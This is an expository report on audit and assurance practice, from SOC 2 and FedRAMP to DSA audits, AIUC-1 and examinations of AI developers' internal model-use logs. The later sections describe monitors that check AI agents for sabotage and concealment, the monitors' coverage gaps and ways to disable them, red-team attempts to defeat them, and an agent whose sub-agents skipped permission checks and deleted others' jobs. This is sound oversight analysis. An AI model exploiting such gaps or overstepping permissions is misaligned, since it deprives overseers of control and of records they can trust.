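AT&T's own auditors used its tool. When a company runs the leaver rule on itself, it is monitoring, and the rule is one of its controls. Vasarhelyi describes auditing as monitoring after the fact, which doesn't let managers step in promptly. An hourly check lets them do so, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of the result.

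An outside auditor can test the rule like any other control, by reading its logic and checking that the lists of leavers and accounts are complete. If the software treats every leaver the same way, she can learn a lot about all 200 from a few tests of its logic.

She could also ask for both lists and compare them herself. She would then be relying on the company's data but not on its settings. However, if she ran the comparison every day and told administrators which logins to disable, she would be operating the control she reports on and couldn't be impartial about it.

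Some companies show customers a web page with the current status of their controls. Customers may find this more useful than a report about last year, but unless an auditor has tested the page, it shows only what the company claims.

### The PCAOB's rules on technology-assisted analysis

Auditors of listed companies can also use software to examine a client's records. The auditor of the AI developer in the earlier example might compare every invoice with the price list instead of testing a sample, as she once would have. The PCAOB calls this technology-assisted analysis.

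In June 2024, the PCAOB (2024) amended two standards it had issued in 2010, one on audit evidence and one on how auditors respond to the risk of errors in the accounts. It wanted to make it less likely that an auditor who uses technology-assisted analysis gives an opinion without enough evidence. The SEC approved the amendments in August (*Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments*, 2024).

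One danger, according to Williams in *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities*, is that the auditor doesn't properly investigate the items that software flags. Suppose the comparison of invoices flags 1,200 of three million. If the auditor explains the first 50 and assumes the rest are similar, she could miss a serious error among the other 1,150. Williams was also concerned that some auditors avoid these methods because they aren't sure the standards allow them, even where the methods would give better evidence.

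Another change requires auditors to evaluate whether electronic information is reliable when a third party sends it to the company and the company passes it on to them. For example, an employment agency might send the company a spreadsheet of contractors who have finished their work, and someone could delete a row before it reaches the auditor. WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) notes that the PCAOB published illustrative examples for this requirement in October 2025.

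The amendments also emphasise controls over information technology, according to the Federal Register. Even an analysis of every invoice can be unreliable if the wrong people can change the usage data behind it.

The new rules apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose year starts in January, the first opinion under them will cover 2026 and appear in early 2027, so it is too soon to know whether audits have improved. The new rules don't apply to SOC 2 or ISO 27001.

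### FedRAMP 20x

The US government is trying something closer to continuous reporting in its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for federal agencies. The older FedRAMP process relies heavily on documents. Under FedRAMP 20x, which began in March 2025, a provider supplies measurements of its security, called Key Security Indicators, and checks many of them automatically.

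Indicators in FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) require a provider to use automation to securely manage the "lifecycle and privileges" of all accounts, to keep reviewing whether each user or device can reach only the resources they need, and to disable or otherwise secure privileged accounts in response to suspicious activity. None of these indicators sets a deadline for removing leavers' access. One provider could meet the account-management indicator by adopting the 24-hour rule, while another might allow 72 hours and have to persuade the assessor that this is secure.

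Providers must show that each measure is in place and that it works. In an example from FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), a provider first shows that its firewall has rules to block certain traffic, then that it is blocking that traffic. For the leaver rule, a provider might show the program that disables accounts, then a record of how quickly it disabled them.

The outside check is still periodic. FedRAMP certifications come in Classes A to D, and for Classes B, C and D an independent assessor must cover every indicator at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires providers of every class to send agencies a report every three months between assessments. An application for certification must show the service's status from a check the provider made within the previous seven days. That information is much more recent than a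 SOC 2 report that a customer reads eight months after the period ended, but it comes from the provider's own checks.

Assessors have to examine the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and FedRAMP tells them not to rely only on documents or screenshots. Providers may use samples, though according to the guidance many automated services don't need to. Assessors may also advise a provider on improving its security during the assessment, unless this is likely to compromise their objectivity, but ISO 27001 certifiers may not suggest how to fix a fault they find.

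Class A, the entry level, relies on an assessment under another security framework. The first one FedRAMP has accepted is a SOC 2 Type 2 report, so a service can enter this programme based on an ordinary periodic audit.

The programme tested the approach in two pilots. The first, from April to September 2025, received 26 complete applications, but demand was so high that the programme finished reviewing only 13, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The second ran until March 2026 and received 14 qualifying applications. The first group of services received pilot authorisations on 6 March, six more providers had them by 27 April, and more were due. FedRAMP (2026) found that automated checks fitted into providers' existing tools, and that reviews went faster when the assessor had read the code behind the checks. But assessors were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover, which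 is a serious gap because agencies depend on them to catch badly written checks.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced final rules in June, which become mandatory for all participants on 1 January 2027. On 2 November, the programme announced its first full Class C certification, roughly equivalent to the old "moderate" level, for the AI company Perplexity. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that 26 companies, including OpenAI for ChatGPT, had received limited pilot certifications while the rules were being written. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reports that by early November the programme had also issued seven Class A certifications but no full ones in Class B or D, and that nearly 100 products, some from Anthropic, had entered the process.

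These figures show that companies want the certification, but not whether certified services have fewer breaches or remove former employees' access faster. A certification for ChatGPT concerns the service that agencies use, so it would be weak evidence about how OpenAI's staff use models that aren't part of that service.

### Compliance platforms and the AICPA's warnings

Private companies sell similar software to businesses that want a SOC 2 report. These compliance platforms connect to a client's systems, collect evidence and show it on a dashboard, so the client no longer has to send its auditor dozens of screenshots. One of them, Vanta, has itself been certified through the government's process. *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026) reported the certification in July, before applications for full Class C certification had opened, so it was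 presumably a pilot certification.

Dozens of vendors now sell this software, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the Journal of Accountancy. Most aren't accounting firms and can't issue a SOC 2 report, so some refer clients to accountants in their networks. Some promise compliance in weeks or even hours, which is possible for a Type 2 report only if the company has already been running its controls and keeping records for the whole period the report covers.

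The article's main concern is how this affects the auditor. An accountant who gets most of her clients through one vendor has a reason to accept its deadlines and avoid findings that would annoy it. People may question her independence if she agrees to unrealistic deadlines or the vendor promises clients a favourable result. If she is short of time, she may also accept a client's answers when she should inspect the evidence.

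Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, says that at some firms "any five of their reports" are identical except for the client's logo. He and the other critics in the article work for competitors of the cheap firms, so they have an interest in saying this. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. They have a point, because a company with 15 employees may need only ordinary controls, and writing each one from scratch would be wasteful.

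Similar wording is therefore weak evidence of a bad audit. Two small software companies that rent the same cloud servers could reasonably have the same controls, and an auditor could test them the same way. It is harder to explain the same sample size for a company with three leavers and one with 300, or identical risks for a payroll service and a games studio.

The AICPA addressed this problem in a May 2026 alert to peer reviewers. According to the Journal of Accountancy, reviewers should now treat a firm's SOC 2 engagements as "nonconforming" if the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients because the firm didn't design them around each client's risks. Nonconforming engagements fall materially short of professional standards.

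According to the alert, reviewing one engagement is often not enough. Reviewers should ask how the firm uses compliance platforms and whether its timelines are reasonable. If they see signs of trouble, they may pick several engagements, often about five, from different partners, and compare the reports with each other and with earlier years' reports. A firm that fails may have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its finished work. AICPA staff also planned to begin contacting the leaders of reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work in June. Experts check some reviewers' conclusions.

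Comparing an auditor's reports is a good way to detect copying, but customers can rarely do it because each usually sees only one. Peer reviewers can, but peer review generally takes place every three years, so a firm could issue many poor reports before anyone compares them.

### The accusations against Delve

In late 2025, outsiders were able to compare reports from one vendor, the compliance platform Delve (founded in 2023), when a spreadsheet that exposed many of its clients' audit reports became publicly accessible. A few hundred clients then received an email about the leak, which claimed that the reports were fraudulent. Someone at one of those clients investigated with people at others and published the results anonymously in March 2026, as deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*.

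The main allegation is that Delve did the auditors' work. Deepdelver says that Delve wrote the tests, conclusions and final reports before any independent review, that the reports were identical from client to client, and that accounting firms simply signed them. If so, the company that helped clients set up their controls was also judging whether they worked. Over 99% of Delve's clients allegedly went through one of two audit firms in the previous six months.

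Deepdelver also accuses Delve of supplying false evidence. Clients could allegedly accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and three ready-made "security incidents" for a simulation. A new client could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any work, and the page for the author's company listed a penetration test that was never done. Deepdelver says most of the connections to other systems were forms for uploading screenshots.

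According to deepdelver, an anonymous accuser who was an unhappy customer, when clients asked about the leak, Delve's leaders denied everything and the company blamed jealous competitors. Deepdelver also admits that their own employer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them.

On the other hand, deepdelver published links to the leaked reports, so others can check how similar they are. Similarity alone wouldn't prove the main allegation, since an auditor could use a vendor's template and still do the tests. The dates on the drafts would be better evidence. If a draft contained the auditor's conclusion about a company's access reviews before the company had uploaded any evidence of them, an innocent explanation would be hard to find.

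If the allegations about screenshots are true, these clients had a periodic audit with its results displayed on a dashboard. A screenshot shows one setting at one moment, even if modern software stores it. Anyone who relies on a compliance platform should therefore ask which results come from a live connection and which from something an employee uploaded.

### Rules, data feeds and unconnected systems

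A live connection removes the problem of small samples for questions like the leaver rule, and it keeps the company's own results no more than an hour old. An outside auditor's opinion on those results still goes out of date, though more frequent reports of the kind FedRAMP requires would help.

The company still writes the rules that the software checks. Suppose the security team is tired of weekend alerts and raises the limit for removing access from 24 hours to 72. The salesman whose login worked for 64 hours, from Friday evening until Monday morning, would no longer trigger an alert. The dashboard would show fewer late removals, although administrators would be no faster. An auditor would find the change in the rule's history, if the company keeps one and she asks for it.

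The data may also be incomplete. If the connection to the personnel system breaks, the software stops receiving records of new leavers and raises no alerts about them. AT&T's lowest level of alarm was for faults like this. The company could also add a fictitious leaver with an active account every week and check that the alert arrives.

AT&T's approach of checking figures against each other can also find unrecorded leavers. If a company starts the quarter with 2,000 employees, hires 60 and records 45 leavers, it should have 2,015. If it pays only 2,011, four people may have left without anyone recording it in the personnel system. This wouldn't catch contractors paid by an agency, but the company could compare its contractor accounts with the agency's invoices.

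Systems that nobody has connected to the monitoring software are harder to deal with. An AI developer could connect its customer-facing servers and leave out its research cluster. It could then truthfully report that no leaver's account on the connected systems had stayed active for more than 24 hours, while former researchers still had accounts on the cluster. An auditor could find those accounts only if her examination covered the cluster, or if she asked for a list of every system the company runs and compared it with the list of connected ones.

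## Where have auditors reported against criteria written for one purpose?

The Trust Services Criteria have to suit a payroll service as well as a games studio, so they leave most of the detail to the company. In a custom-criteria engagement, somebody writes criteria for one subject. Accountants have used such criteria to give opinions on a set of checklists, Facebook's privacy programme and whether the largest online platforms in Europe comply with the law. Some of these opinions were much more informative than others.

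### Thomson Reuters' practice aids

Thomson Reuters sells accounting firms practice aids for SOC 2 engagements, including checklists, test programmes and sample reports. Its *Independent Accountant's Report* contains an outside accountant's opinion, dated 31 March 2026, on whether these aids agree with the AICPA's standards. The opinion is two sentences long, and an attachment sets out the criteria in full.

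Four of the criteria concern the content of the aids. For example, the aids may paraphrase a standard only if the meaning stays the same, and they must identify any material that comes from common practice rather than the standards. A checklist that listed quarterly access reviews as a SOC 2 requirement would fail, because the AICPA sets no interval. If a checklist recommended testing 25 items, it could pass by labeling that number as common practice.

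Another twelve criteria concern Thomson Reuters' own description of the aids. The company must identify any parts of the aids that the description doesn't address, and any relevant standards that the aids don't fully cover. SOC 2 has no general duty like this. The criteria still contain a blank for the product's name, which suggests that Thomson Reuters used a standard text rather than writing criteria to suit itself.

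The accountant's task was easy because she could compare one fixed text with another. Her opinion doesn't cover whether firms that use the aids do good audits. She also restricted the report to Thomson Reuters' management, the users and potential users of the aids, and those users' peer reviewers and regulators.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle FTC charges that it had misled users about privacy. The resulting order took effect in August 2012 and required a comprehensive privacy programme. It also required an outside auditor to assess the company's privacy practices every two years, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group that obtained the assessments through a freedom of information request.

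Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018) covers the two years to 11 February 2015. PwC examined management's assertion that the programme was in place and its controls were working, "based on Company-specific criteria". The FTC had set the goal, Facebook had described the controls it would use to reach it, and PwC tested Facebook against that description. PwC (2018) had already given a favourable opinion on the first 180 days under the order.

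The arrangement gave no warning about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. An academic used a personality quiz to collect data about Facebook users and their friends, then passed it to the consultancy. The data covered as many as 87 million people. Facebook found out in late 2015, according to MIT Technology Review, but the public didn't learn the scale until March 2018.

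PwC's next assessment covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017. In an opinion quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, PwC concluded that the controls had operated "with sufficient effectiveness" throughout the period. News outlets disagree about when PwC signed the opinion. 9to5Mac, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives April 2017, and Firstpost's *Facebook's privacy practices were cleared by PwC*, a Reuters story, gives December. By either date, Facebook had known about the Cambridge Analytica data transfers for more than a year. When the opinion became news in 2018, it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the transfers or was required to.

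If PwC didn't know about the incident, it may have missed it, but an auditor who knew about it could perhaps have reached the same opinion. The quiz collected most of its data in 2014, when Facebook still let apps collect data about a user's friends. A control such as "apps receive only the data that users' settings allow" could have worked as Facebook described it. The events of the 2015 to 2017 period were mostly Facebook's response, which included accepting written assurances that the data had been deleted. An auditor would have had reason to test that response only if the programme included a commitment to verify such deletions, or if she judged that a programme without verification was badly designed.

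Senator Catherine Cortez Masto argued that Facebook hadn't met the order's requirements because it shouldn't have buried users' consent in their privacy settings, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. She took her criteria from the order, while PwC took its criteria from Facebook's own account of its programme, so they could have reached different conclusions from the same facts about those settings.

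Few people could have challenged PwC's choice of criteria, because the firm wrote its reports for Facebook and the government and marked them highly confidential. The public later got only heavily redacted copies. The FTC could read the full reports, but its leaders and veterans recognised potential conflicts of interest in the arrangement, according to the Daily Herald. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the newspaper that the country had been trying to regulate privacy "on the cheap".

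In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a new order, which took effect in 2020. The assessor must now gather facts, draw samples and run tests independently, and can't rely primarily on assertions by Facebook's management. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The assessor also reports every quarter to a privacy committee of Facebook's board. When an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must send its documentation to both the FTC and the assessor. An assessor should therefore no longer have to discover something like Cambridge Analytica on its own.

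Under the new order, however, the new assessor found gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The FTC cited them in May 2023 when it proposed tighter restrictions on the company, by then called Meta. Meta disputed the FTC's case. This shows that an assessor whom the company pays can report serious problems, but it doesn't prove that PwC would have found similar gaps under the same rules, because the new assessor examined a later and more demanding programme.

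### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services and places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's rules require these audits to provide reasonable assurance, the same level as a SOC 2 examination.

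EU lawmakers wrote the obligations, and some are easy to measure. For example, a platform must keep every advertisement it shows in a public archive until a year after the advertisement last ran. An auditor can check this by looking up 60 advertisements that ran ten months ago. But a platform must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society, such as harm to public debate, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether it has.

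For duties like this, the platforms partly set the criteria themselves. A platform might decide that its measures are effective if staff deal with 95% of reported posts within two days, and the auditor might test whether they do. When such benchmarks are disclosed, readers can at least object to them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes the first audits but counts this disclosure among their few useful features.

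Some platforms also decided that certain provisions of the Act were not obligations and treated them as out of scope, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. They had less freedom to set the scope than a company has under SOC 2, because the Act's provisions are public and a reader can check which ones are missing.

The auditors checked conduct more directly than most SOC 2 testing does. According to KPMG, in the first round they mostly used substantive testing, which checks the outcome directly, or a mixture of substantive and control testing. For example, the Act requires a platform to give users a reason when it removes their posts. An auditor doing a substantive test could take a sample of removed posts and see whether each user received a reason, while a control test might only establish that the platform had a working procedure for sending them.

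Platforms had to publish their first reports by 28 November 2024, and 18 of the 19 platforms received adverse or qualified opinions, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Only Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had no negative conclusion on any provision. These overall opinions are of little use for comparing platforms, because a platform that failed on one provision could end up in the same group as one that failed on twenty.

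KPMG (2026) gives a more detailed comparison of the first two rounds.

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These figures can't be shares of platforms, since 18 out of 19 is 95%, so KPMG is presumably counting conclusions on individual provisions. The fall in negative conclusions may mean platforms fixed the faults their auditors found. But more platforms were due to join in the second year, and some existing ones may have changed auditors or benchmarks. KPMG also notes that the Commission's own investigations still constrained the overall conclusions.

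At least one platform has changed auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) accuses X of hiring a new firm, BDO, instead of working on the first auditor's recommendations. A company may replace an auditor for ordinary reasons such as price, and BDO had to reach its own conclusions. Still, a platform that can choose its auditor every year has some power over a firm that wants to keep the work. The Act gives readers a partial remedy by requiring the platform to state in writing, for each recommendation, what it has done or why it hasn't acted.

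The platforms must also publish the audit reports, although they may remove confidential passages. The report that X (2025) published for 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 is 86 pages long and includes the auditor's report, a statement by X's management, and the auditor's tests and results. Anyone can read it, unlike a SOC 2 report with similar detail.

### The AICPA and AIUC-1

In October 2026, the AICPA announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that certifies and insures AI agents. Their certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports the partners' claim that it provides the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems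 and agents.

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls, which cover risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios based on real incidents and repeats the tests every quarter, according to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm that AIUC authorised. An audit firm also reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), another accredited firm. AIUC then decides whether to issue the certificate.

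Testing the agents goes well beyond checking that a company has a policy on them, because a test can show that an agent leaks data when tricked, whatever management has asserted. But AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, and it also sells insurance for agents. If it bears the losses when a certified agent fails, it has a good reason to be strict. If other insurers bear them, its income depends mostly on companies wanting the certificate.

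AIUC-1 covers the agent, not the people who use it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certificates to its public registry so that businesses can identify providers with safe agents, which suggests that buyers are the main audience. Sensiba lists internal automation and writing production code among the jobs agents do, so a developer could perhaps get certification for an agent that only its own staff use. KPMG (2026) had one of its own platforms certified after more than 900 technical tests.

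Such a certificate would still reveal little about staff conduct. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer tells an agent to look for ways into another company's network. AIUC's tests might show how often the agent refuses such instructions, but not whether anybody gave it one last year. The audit firm might notice the instruction, but only if it read that part of the logs and judged the request as well as the agent's response. The engineer might also be using a version of the model whose safeguards the developer had deliberately removed, and which it would have little reason to submit.

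### Why some reports were more informative

A favourable opinion is informative only if a company with an unsound programme would probably not have received it. Suppose half of all privacy programmes are sound, and an auditor gives favourable opinions to 95% of the sound ones. If she also gives them to 90% of the unsound ones, a favourable opinion should raise a reader's estimate that the programme is sound from 50% to only about 51%. If she gives them to only 30% of the unsound ones, the estimate should rise to 76%. Nobody knows these rates for PwC or the DSA auditors, but their engagements differ in ways that should affect the rates.

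| Engagement | Who wrote the criteria | Main evidence | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Apparently a standard text | The aids and the standards | Users, potential users, peer reviewers and regulators |
| Facebook, 2012 order | Facebook, under a general order | Tests of the controls in management's assertion | Facebook and the FTC; later the public, with redactions |
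| Facebook, 2019 order | The FTC in more detail, with Facebook designing the controls | The assessor's own fact-gathering and tests | Facebook and the FTC |
| DSA audits | EU lawmakers, with benchmarks from the platforms | Mostly tests of outcomes, some of controls | Anyone, apart from confidential passages |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with a group of security executives | Attacks on the agent; code, configuration and logs | Anyone can see who is on the registry |

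Company-written criteria did the most damage in the first Facebook assessments, because PwC tied its opinion to management's description of the programme. If that description left out an important risk, more samples or more sceptical staff wouldn't have helped much. An audit can still be useful when the company helps to write the criteria. The DSA platforms chose some of their own benchmarks, and nearly all of them still got negative or qualified opinions. Their auditors had to reach a conclusion on each provision of a law that the platforms hadn't written, so a platform couldn't pass just by meeting its own targets.

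The two Facebook orders provide the best evidence on management's statements because they cover the same company, but the FTC changed several things at once. The second assessor may have found more because it had to gather its own facts, because the FTC could remove it, or because Facebook was under scrutiny after Cambridge Analytica. The duty to report incidents may matter as much as any of these. A sample could easily miss one dishonest app developer among many thousands, but a company that must report incidents has to tell the assessor about that developer.

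Publishing audit reports lets outsiders notice things that the auditor and the regulator missed or didn't pursue. The FTC had PwC's full report and made no public objection before the scandal. Because the DSA reports were public, researchers could criticise the platforms' benchmarks within months and point out X's change of auditor. But publishing some test results would help attackers, and a company may tell its auditor less if it expects competitors to read the report. Under the DSA, platforms can remove confidential passages from the public version but send the complete report to the regulators. This works only if the regulators read the passages the public can't see, and the FTC's experience gives some reason to doubt that they will.

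## What would an examination of internal model-use records test?

An accountant who reports on how an AI developer's staff use its models has to work from usage records, which show who or what used a model, when, which version, under what permissions and for what purpose. Internal use means use by the developer's own staff or by agents they start, and it includes use of unreleased models and of versions with their safeguards removed.

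### What developers say they record

Developers have published little about these records. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, studied offline monitoring, in which software reads records of use after the event. Its paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* names only two companies known to have published anything about their offline monitoring, Anthropic and OpenAI, so Google DeepMind apparently had not.

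SecurityBrief New Zealand reports OpenAI's figures from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents, which cover tens of millions of trajectories (the full sequences of an agent's steps). The monitoring software raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it, and none at the highest level. It also flagged every case that employees had reported, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious ones. In the comments on *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, a LessWrong copy of the company's statement, someone who seems to speak for OpenAI's team says that several monitors check every trajectory.

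Anthropic has published more, including an appendix on monitoring internal use in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). A post on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists how much the monitoring software reads.

| Internal use | Share the software reads |
|---|---|
| Models' written reasoning in the most common agent software | All |
| Models' written reasoning elsewhere, where there are signs of tool use | 5% |
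| Prompts and outputs in the most common coding agents, where the model might do something with a large effect | 25% |
| Other requests sent by programs, with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These are shares of what Anthropic monitors, and it records more than it monitors. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it leaves some non-coding use out of monitoring but logs most of that use. Anthropic also admits that the monitoring system doesn't cover some use by agents and can be disabled in simple ways. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models by agents.

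The monitors mainly check for misbehaviour by models, such as seriously violating a user's intent, sabotaging a task or trying to hide what they were doing. If an engineer asks an agent to break into another company's network and it complies, that might not trigger any of these checks. But by the time its models can automate much of its research, Anthropic aims to keep "logs for all critical AI development activities" and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI.

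The August report also describes two gaps in recording. In the first, an employee whose use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

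The second gap lasted eleven months and involved about 50,000 outside contractors who give feedback on the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. According to rud.is, the missing log was the record of the filters' alerts. Anthropic still had transcripts, searched them and found no worrying misuse.

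Agents make it harder to tell who used a model. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by the company's own researchers (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August 2026 interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The researchers estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Most requests in a log of internal model use probably come from software that nobody is watching, and if a record names only the agent, an examiner won't know whom to ask about it.

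These are mostly the companies' own accounts. Early in 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment of part of the August report for METR, was based only on the report itself.

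### Three kinds of engagement

According to the Journal of Accountancy, Section 105 of the AICPA's attestation standards applies to every engagement, and the accountant adds a section for the level of service and, for some subjects, a third section. Three of the level-of-service sections could apply to usage records.

| Section | Who measures the records against the criteria | What the reader gets |
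|---|---|---|
| 205, assertion-based examination | The company, which makes a written assertion that the accountant tests | An opinion with reasonable assurance |
| 206, direct examination | The accountant | An opinion with reasonable assurance |
| 215, agreed-upon procedures | Nobody; the accountant carries out agreed steps | A list of findings and no opinion |

Under section 205, managers would have to state something like "every route to our models produced usage records throughout the year". They would need their own evidence for this, so the developer would have to check its logs before the accountant arrived. A reader could conclude that the records were complete in all material respects and that named managers had vouched for this.

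A direct examination might suit a developer that has never measured its own logging, although according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020) the developer would still have to acknowledge responsibility for what is being examined. The reader gets the same level of assurance but learns less about whether the developer can check itself.

Accountants can't use direct examinations to report on compliance with laws. If a state required developers to log internal use, an accountant reporting on compliance with that law would need management's assertion.

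Under the AICPA's current section 215, the accountant might report that she sent 60 test requests and found 55 of them in the log. The reader has to decide whether that is good enough and whether 60 requests were the right test. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, an older standard, the people who agree on the procedures are responsible for whether those procedures are sufficient, and only they may use the report. Section 215 is less strict about who may read it. This kind of report is cheap and specific, which makes it a reasonable first step.

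A review, which provides limited assurance, would be a poor choice because readers of usage records mostly want to know whether the records are complete. Under the AICPA's 2026 drafts, an accountant doing a review wouldn't have to get evidence that the information she uses is accurate and complete, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026).

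The drafts would make section 205 stricter by requiring an accountant to get that evidence in an examination and by setting more demanding rules on assessing risk, including the risk of fraud. Both changes matter here because the developer's own staff produce the log, and some of them might have a reason to alter it. The drafts change sections 206 and 215 only to keep them consistent with the rest, so a direct examination could end up with less demanding rules than an assertion-based one.

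GAO (2026) supported bringing section 205 into line with the rules for financial audits, but asked the AICPA to plan how it would keep the two aligned. It also objected to the draft rule that an accountant should withdraw "when practicable" if the client refuses to sign an assertion, because the phrase could cause confusion in government work. The AICPA had not issued a final standard by 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), so the existing sections apply for now.

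### Eight criteria and a test of each

The criteria below are this reference's own illustration. The right-hand column tests whether each one is measurable.

| | Criterion | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every route by which staff or their agents can reach a listed model writes a usage record for each request. | Yes, given a list of models and a definition of "route" |
| 2 | Each record shows the login, time, model version, permissions and stated purpose. | Yes, on whether a purpose is there, but not on whether it is a good one |
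| 3 | Each record of an agent's request leads to one current employee who answers for that agent. | Yes, if the log keeps the chain from agent to agent |
| 4 | Nobody whose use the log describes can change or delete entries for two years. | Yes |
| 5 | Before anyone uses a version with safeguards removed, a second person from outside the user's project approves it. | Yes, given a list of those versions and settings |
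| 6 | Someone outside the user's reporting line resolves flagged use within ten working days. | Yes, if "resolves" means recording one of a fixed set of outcomes |
| 7 | The company's figure for the share of records its monitoring software reads is correct to within a tenth of its value. | Yes |
| 8 | Staff use the models only for proper purposes. | No |

Criterion 1 depends heavily on how it defines routes and models. A route could be a chat window, a coding agent, a researcher's notebook, the software that runs safety tests, or a direct connection to the servers. If the company's list omits a route, the log can be complete for every listed route and still miss a great deal. The list of models matters as much. Anthropic revealed in August that it has an internal-only model, which it calls Model 2. If the criteria covered only models that customers can buy, the examination would leave out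 Model 2, the model Anthropic's staff might most want to misuse.

Criterion 3 needs a rule for staff who leave. If an engineer leaves on Friday and his agents keep running over the weekend, the log will still list him on Monday, when he no longer works there. The company could require administrators to stop his agents or transfer them to someone else on his last day, and the auditor could test this along with the removal of his login.

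In criterion 5, it is unclear whether "safeguards removed" includes a version with one of six filters switched off. It is easier to list the settings that count and have the software refuse any session that uses them without an approval on file. A few attempts to start such a session without approval would then test the control for everyone.

Criterion 7 is based on GovAI's recommendation that companies report the share of outputs they monitor for each type of internal use. The auditor could check the figure by counting, but the reader would have to judge whether 0.2% is enough.

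### Comparing the log with the servers

Suppose the AI developer with 2,000 staff has asked for an examination against these criteria. All the figures from here on are invented.

The auditor begins with criterion 1, for which she needs a count of requests that doesn't come from the log. She takes the June total from the counters kept by the inference servers, the computers that run the models, and subtracts any requests that should not have produced a usage record.

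| | Requests in June |
|---|---|
| Servers' own count | 48,600,000 |
| Less automatic health checks, with which the system tests the servers | 3,100,000 |
| Less requests that the servers ran twice after a fault | 1,250,000 |
| Less requests served in June but recorded in July (net of the same effect at the end of May) | 10,000 |
| Records the log should contain | 44,240,000 |
| Records the log contains | 44,151,520 |
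| Missing records | 88,480 |

The log is missing 0.2% of the records it should contain. In a financial audit she might well accept a gap that small. Here she should first find out where the missing records come from, so she repeats the calculation for each cluster of servers.

| Cluster | Should contain | Contains | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 31,000,000 | 30,999,100 | 900 | 0.003% |
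| Chat and office tools | 12,400,000 | 12,399,420 | 580 | 0.005% |
| Research | 840,000 | 753,000 | 87,000 | 10.4% |

The two small gaps are probably accidents. If the 900 missing records all fall in the two minutes when the logging program restarted, the restart is a harmless explanation that she can check. The research cluster is more concerning because, at about 500 requests a session, its 87,000 requests amount to about 174 sessions with no record of who ran them.

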